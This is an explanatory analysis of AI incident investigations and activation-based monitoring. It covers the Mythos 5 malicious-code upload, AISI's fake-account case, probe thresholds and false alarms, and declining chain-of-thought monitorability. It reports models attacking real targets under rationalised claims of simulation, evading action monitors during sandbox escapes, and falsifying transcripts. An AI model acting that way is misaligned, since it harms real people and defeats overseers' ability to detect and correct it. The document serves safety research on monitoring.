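Anthropic also compared what Mythos 5 wrote with what its activations contained. The template lens detected words for uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model had written no such words in either case.

A difference of 3.4 percentage points is small, and the uncertainty may not have been about whether the internet was real, since the model was also unsure whether its next step would work. Even if the doubt was about the simulation, an honest reasoner could write "this is simulated" while considering it only probable. The result suggests that the model sounded more confident than its activations warranted, but it doesn't show that the model represented the statement as false.

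The natural language autoencoder (NLA) gave a more direct reading. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, an NLA explanation indicated that something was real. Anthropic excluded cases where the nearby text already mentioned or questioned reality, since the NLA might have just repeated that text.

However, "real" has more than one meaning. Some explanations described a real payment page or a real database. This might mean that the page was outside any simulation, or only that it had loaded and worked as expected. The NLA may also have confabulated. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the same NLA's explanations mention reality when a model really is working in a simulation. If that figure were also 19%, the readings would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

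Anthropic then applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told the researchers that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. For each answer, Anthropic generated five sets of explanations and counted a signal as stable only if at least three of the five sets indicated rationalisation at ten or more tokens. By this rule, 103 answers (4%) had a stable signal. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

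Anthropic points out a benign reading of these results. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards, so an explanation about building a justification might just describe the text. Because the threshold was strict, the remaining 96% of answers may also contain rationalisation.

Anthropic considers the activation evidence inconclusive by itself and only a weak sign that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. This seems right. The resampling results are already evidence against an honest mistake, and the activation readings add a little evidence that the model had some hidden doubt, but the readings are too weak to show that Mythos 5 was pretending.

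### The research model and its comparison group

The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it had found a replica of the whole internet. In its written reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system. Another copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 66% of it to be signs of a real system. Anthropic replayed the period many times, and the model reached the same conclusion in 75% of the replays.

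The model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts from that point. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within the next 100. If its decisions were closely related to one another, it might almost never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from its results how long the attack would otherwise have continued.

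Researchers could change whether the model stopped by inserting a sentence at the start of its reasoning. The model stopped in every restart with a statement that the situation was real, in 14% of those with a neutral sentence, and in none with a statement that the internet was simulated. What this model wrote about its surroundings could therefore influence its actions. When Anthropic added instructions that allowed the research model to end a broken exercise without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

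When Anthropic suggested to the research model that it had been biased, the model at least partly agreed in every answer. But Anthropic described the bias before asking about it, so the model may have just been agreeing with the questioner.

The NLA showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in the research model's transcript, where the model had established that its internet access was real but kept coming up with reasons to continue. Otherwise, Anthropic found no evidence in the activations behind the model's written reasoning that it was hiding doubts about the simulation.

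Anthropic then asked the research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said no in 225 answers, but in 210 of these it carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalisation signal. For comparison, Anthropic examined answers in which the model acknowledged that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal.

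This comparison gives only limited support to the idea that the model was rationalising. Anthropic doesn't report how many answers the comparison group contained. If the true rate were the same as in the first group, about 5%, a group of 15 answers would have no signals about half the time. With about 60 answers, that chance would fall to 5%.

A larger group would still not rule out the benign reading. A model that decides to stop doesn't write an argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely described the text would produce no description of a justification. A better comparison would use answers that argue for continuing in an environment that really is simulated. If the rationalisation signal appeared just as often in those answers, it would probably reflect the written argument rather than a motive behind it.

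### Why Opus 4.7 continued

The same methods pointed to a different explanation for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic asked the model whether the company it was attacking was real, it said yes in 89% of answers. In 75% of answers, it also said it had authorisation, usually on the assumption that the company was cooperating with the organisers.

The resampling results fit that account. Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system in 69% of unedited continuations. Adding a record that showed a long-established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity only read information. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

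Opus 4.7 was still reckless, because it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of resampled continuations. Ambiguous evidence that the situation was real had little effect on either Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, but Opus 4.7's behaviour did depend on whether it appeared to have permission. An investigator who assumed that both models acted for the same reason would have missed this difference.

### Looking for causes in training

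An explanation of the incident can also cover why Mythos 5 was prone to biased reasoning. Anthropic found milder examples in the model's training, such as deciding that it could ignore an instruction because the tests wouldn't check for compliance. These fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% as training progressed, so the training didn't obviously reward them.

In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that a website or program was simulated. Anthropic suggests that frequent training in simulated environments may make models too ready to assume they are in one.

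In a more direct test, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained one copy with additional exercises that taught it to respect boundaries. For example, the copy was rewarded for accepting that it could not complete a task. In simulated tests, the original checkpoint averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more severe biased reasoning. The copy averaged 2.8, and the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

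Anthropic had left out early versions of such exercises when training the released Mythos 5, partly because its staff found a model trained without them more useful. It now considers this a mistake. The comparison is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning in such tests, but it can't show that they would have prevented this upload. Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

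### Two reports on a separate incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never approved it, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

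According to The Record, AISI admitted that its own test design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic had found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of its actions.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the transcript up to just before the model submitted the code, then edited the summary. They added up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

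After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Anthropic found a smaller gap between words and actions in September, when a single plain statement stopped the original upload. The momentum effect might explain the difference, because Anthropic's statement was among the last things the model read before it committed to the upload, whereas AISI's clarifications were part of a summary of an attack already under way. The studies also measured different outcomes, since AISI counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

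Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

They also compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them most often. A common one was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain its errors. Some more capable models can construct more elaborate excuses.

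All the invalid arguments supported the view that the developer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", which is much the same as what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. But the developer was real, so models could give sound arguments for that conclusion and had to rely on bad ones for the opposite. A fairer test would include a matching case with a simulated developer. If models then gave few invalid arguments that the developer was real, the evidence for bias would be stronger.

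AISI and Anthropic disagree mainly about why newer models did better. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic cites improved alignment training as a possible reason. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of training from that of evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

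Anthropic's experiment with extra training exercises supports its explanation, unless those exercises also made the model better at recognising tests. Researchers could check this by suppressing directions for test awareness in the newer models, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5.1 then attacked much more often in AISI's scenarios, and suppressing unrelated directions didn't have the same effect, test awareness would probably explain part of its improvement.

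### A procedure for the next incident

These investigations suggest an order of work for explaining a model's action after the event:

1. List the rival explanations and write down what each predicts before running any experiments. Otherwise, it is easy to find a way to fit almost any result to a favoured explanation.
2. Resample from several points, including some before the first harmful action. Edit one piece of information at a time, and include an irrelevant edit of similar length as a control.
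3. Choose in advance which tokens to examine in the activations and what will count as a signal. Apply the same rule to similar text from a model whose situation is known.
4. Change the suspected activation pattern at the restart point and measure whether the action changes.
5. Report every result, including those that support different explanations.

The September assessment did not include the fourth step. It used no steering, ablation or patching, so its NLA and template-lens results show only what researchers could read from the activations. To test whether the patterns affected behaviour, researchers could find a direction that distinguishes real surroundings from simulated ones and add it just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. If the model had honestly mistaken real targets for simulated ones, this should reduce attacks more than adding unrelated directions of equal size. If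 the model already represented its targets as real and was pretending otherwise, it should have little effect.

The fifth step matters because the methods gave conflicting impressions. The research model readily admitted bias when questioned, but its activations contained few signs that it had hidden doubts while reasoning. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of itself. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript so others could build on the analysis, and agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

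## Deciding whether to rely on activations for monitoring

An activation pattern that separates good runs from bad ones in an experiment can be almost useless for monitoring. An investigator can spend weeks on one transcript, but a monitor has to judge every action while the agent is still working. Nearly all of those actions are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

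### What an alert is worth

Suppose a developer monitors 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are misaligned. The monitor catches 95% of the misaligned actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If the developer could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% without losing any true alerts, there would be only about 100 false alerts, and about half of all alerts would be real.

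Whether half is good enough depends on what the developer does with an alert. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, H the harm prevented by acting on a real one, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting on every alert is worthwhile on average if

pH > (1 − p)C

At the 1% false-alarm rate, H has to be more than about 105 times C. Pausing the agent for a few seconds while a second monitor checks the action disrupts so little that it could easily meet this condition, but ending a day-long task might not. At the 0.01% rate, H only has to be slightly larger than C.

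False alarms also accumulate over a long task. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the session where it published the malicious package. If errors were independent, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per action would have a 17% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless session of that length. At 1% per action, a false alarm would be practically certain.

Some misbehaviour is much more common than in this example. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in a similar share. At a 2% base rate, if a monitor judging whole sessions caught 95% of cases and raised false alarms on 1% of the other sessions, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. Error rates that are far too high for detecting rare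 attacks can therefore be acceptable for detecting everyday dishonesty.

A monitor for rare events can use only thresholds that produce very few false alarms. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show whether such a monitor is usable. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had a high AUROC but missed most deceptive runs when its threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns. Even that false-alarm rate is 100 times the 0.01% rate above.

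### Setting the threshold

A probe produces a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which that score raises an alert. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chose this threshold for probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, not misconduct by the model itself, but many of the engineering problems are the same.

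The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of several error rates:

weighted error = Σwᵢeᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one kind of prompt and wᵢ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity a weight of 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The weights reflect a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, and a developer watching for an agent that might sabotage its own safety tests would probably give misses a much larger weight.

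Kramár and colleagues also chose the threshold on different data from the final test data. For ordinary traffic, they set it on prompts unrelated to coding and tested it on coding prompts. If the two sets had been similar, the measured error rates would probably have been lower than those in real use.

### Longer contexts and new models

A threshold that works on short texts can fail badly on long ones. Most of the probes in the Gemini study were trained only on short prompts. The researchers then tested them on attacks placed beside or among large amounts of code, often in prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

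| Monitor | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe averaged over short windows, using the highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
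| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging hid the short attacks, and taking the highest scores caused many false alarms. The ten-token windows are a compromise between the two. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked. It cut the share of long attacks the probe missed to 1.3%, but training became 22 times as expensive. A developer who has tested a monitor only on short conversations knows little about how it will perform on agents' transcripts, which are often very long.

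A probe's direction belongs to one model's activation space, so a newly trained model needs a new probe. After a smaller update, the old probe may still run, but its scores can shift. Suppose harmless actions have normally distributed scores and the threshold is three standard deviations above their average, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13%. If an update raises all the scores by 0.7 standard deviations, the rate rises about eightfold, to roughly 1.1%.

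Staff would soon notice eight times as many alerts. A downward shift is more dangerous because fewer alerts look like an improvement. To catch it, the developer has to keep a set of known misaligned transcripts, run each new version of the model on them and check whether the probe still flags them. This check is imperfect because the new version didn't write those transcripts.

### Too few real cases

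Developers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate fairly well because they have plenty of harmless actions to test it on. If it raises no alarms on 30,000 of them, the true rate is probably below 0.01%. Developers have far fewer natural examples of serious misbehaviour, so they can measure its catch rate less precisely. If a monitor catches 19 of 20 known cases, its measured catch rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to nearly 100%. If it caught 190 of 200, the interval would be about 91% to 98%.

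Researchers can get the missing numbers from staged cases and model organisms, but the resulting estimate will be precise only for staged cases. Earlier experiments showed that a probe may do much worse on spontaneous deception than on deception that researchers told the model to carry out.

Using the monitor doesn't solve this problem, because the missed cases stay hidden among the actions it didn't flag. In the example with a million actions, the first monitor misses five and leaves about 990,000 unflagged. If staff reviewed 10,000 of those at random, they would expect to find 0.05 misaligned actions. They would almost certainly find none, and would probably still find none if the monitor had missed 50.

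### How activation monitors compare with text monitors

Many developers already use a second language model to monitor what an agent does and writes. This kind of monitor needs no labelled examples, can be used on a new agent without retraining, and can give reasons that a person can check. An activation monitor has to add something to this to justify the effort of building and maintaining it.

Monitoring activations isn't consistently more accurate than monitoring text. Probes beat a text monitor at flagging sabotage in *Telling FIBS*, but a simple word-counting classifier nearly matched Raghav's probe for leaked secrets. In the Gemini study, the windowed probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts. The probe did worse mainly on less direct attacks. It missed 26% of those that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42%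 of those disguised as part of a story, compared with 21% for Flash.

The clearest advantage of monitoring activations is its low cost. Having a comparably capable model read every interaction could double the cost of running the service. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitors.

Probes are useful as a first filter. In a *cascade*, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. In the Gemini study, sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

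A simpler cascade sends every alert to the second monitor. In the example with 1% false alarms, a language model would read about 10,000 actions instead of a million. If it confirmed 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. This calculation assumes that the language model is no more likely to flag the harmless actions that the probe flagged than other harmless actions. The cascade would still miss the five actions that the probe missed, because they never reach the second monitor.

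A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can detect only what the agent writes. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) makes this point about tests in which a model may rely on a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examines subtler cases, such as a recommendation swayed by a background detail the user mentioned.

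The agent's written reasoning can also mislead the monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, September 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Biased reasoning is an obvious cause. For example, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated, and a monitor that accepted this would have had little reason to stop the upload. A developer can reduce the risk by adding a second monitor that sees only the actions, but that monitor misses whatever the reasoning would have revealed.

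A probe can miss a kind of misbehaviour that was absent from its training data, and an NLA can describe a motive that the activation doesn't contain. Neither monitor needs the agent to write down its reasoning, which matters more as models learn to reason without writing.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour but warned that this opportunity might be fragile. The evidence was still fairly reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. In May, Jordan Taylor of AISI gave a similar personal view that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, for instance through their written reasoning or because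 they admit it.

By December the picture was worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the main figures:

- Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.
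- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the least protected of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

The first result is the most relevant to activation monitoring. An agent that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its steps may also be able to work out a short plan the same way, although the test didn't involve misbehaviour. The second result shows what models can do when instructed, but the researchers had no data on how often they do it in ordinary use.

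The 45% figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If the refusal rate was the same in this sandbox, about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

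*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from OpenAI's alignment team, also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. It found that better text prediction during pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. The paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

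These results show a growing need for monitors that catch what text monitors miss, but they don't show that activation monitors will do so. Activation monitors may also degrade. Training a model against any monitor can weaken the monitor's signal because, as *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues, more training can make the model better at evading it.

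Some of the decline may be avoidable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor that the model could learn to evade. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, it also helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

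### What developers do

Google DeepMind has put probes that detect cyberattack requests into the public versions of Gemini. This shows that activation monitoring can work at very large scale, at least for spotting harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Anthropic has gone further towards monitoring the model's own conduct. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason Lindsey gives for the work is that models are becoming harder to monitor. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

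NLAs often get details wrong and take too much compute to run on every token of a long session, so other safeguards remain necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Human reviewers can also miss real problems. The same post reports that they dismissed automated monitors' flags on some flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers who face 9,999 false alerts for every 95 true ones would be under much more pressure to dismiss true alerts.

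A monitor also helps only if it is running. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in OpenAI's and METR's reports on the incident. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. This is a reason to keep a record of activations, which an agent can't change by editing its transcript.

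monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check such matters. Among the claims they would test are that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last is a particular concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the agent's faults. A linear probe is too simple to have aims of its own, but a verbaliser that began as a copy of the model raises the same concern.

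### Can interpretability become reliable enough?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligent systems, whether or not they use interpretability. Nanda still wants more interpretability research, as one layer of defence among several, because it can make monitoring more reliable. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a later interview, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

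One reason to doubt activation monitoring is that it is hard to prove a model isn't deceptive. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises the question of how researchers who find no sign of deception could know that they hadn't missed it. A monitor that raises no alarm is reassuring only if it would have caught the kind of deception in question, and there are too few natural cases to estimate how often it would.

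Others are more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread early evidence that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata reports that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and says the outlook may be far better than researchers feared. Anthropic says its plain-language tools make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Henry points out that a model can defeat a behavioural test by acting differently when watched, but that this doesn't obviously defeat a tool that reads what the model computes.

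These arguments give reasons to expect better tools, but none includes a figure for how often those tools would catch natural deception. A researcher could understand every neuron separately and still not recognise a deceptive plan that involves thousands of them. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that verbalisers, which describe activations in plain language, can confabulate, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation.

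On present evidence, Nanda's position is stronger, and Anthropic's description of its monitors is consistent with it. But how much an extra layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a text monitor misses 10 of 100 misaligned actions and an activation monitor misses 20. If their errors are independent, both will miss only about two. If the activation monitor misses everything the text monitor misses, it adds false alarms but no detections.

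The Gemini cascade suggests that probes and language models make partly different errors on harmful requests. For misaligned agents, the most important cases are those where the model works out what to do without writing it down. An activation monitor could help most in these cases, but researchers also have the fewest reliable labels for them, because the text doesn't show which runs they are.
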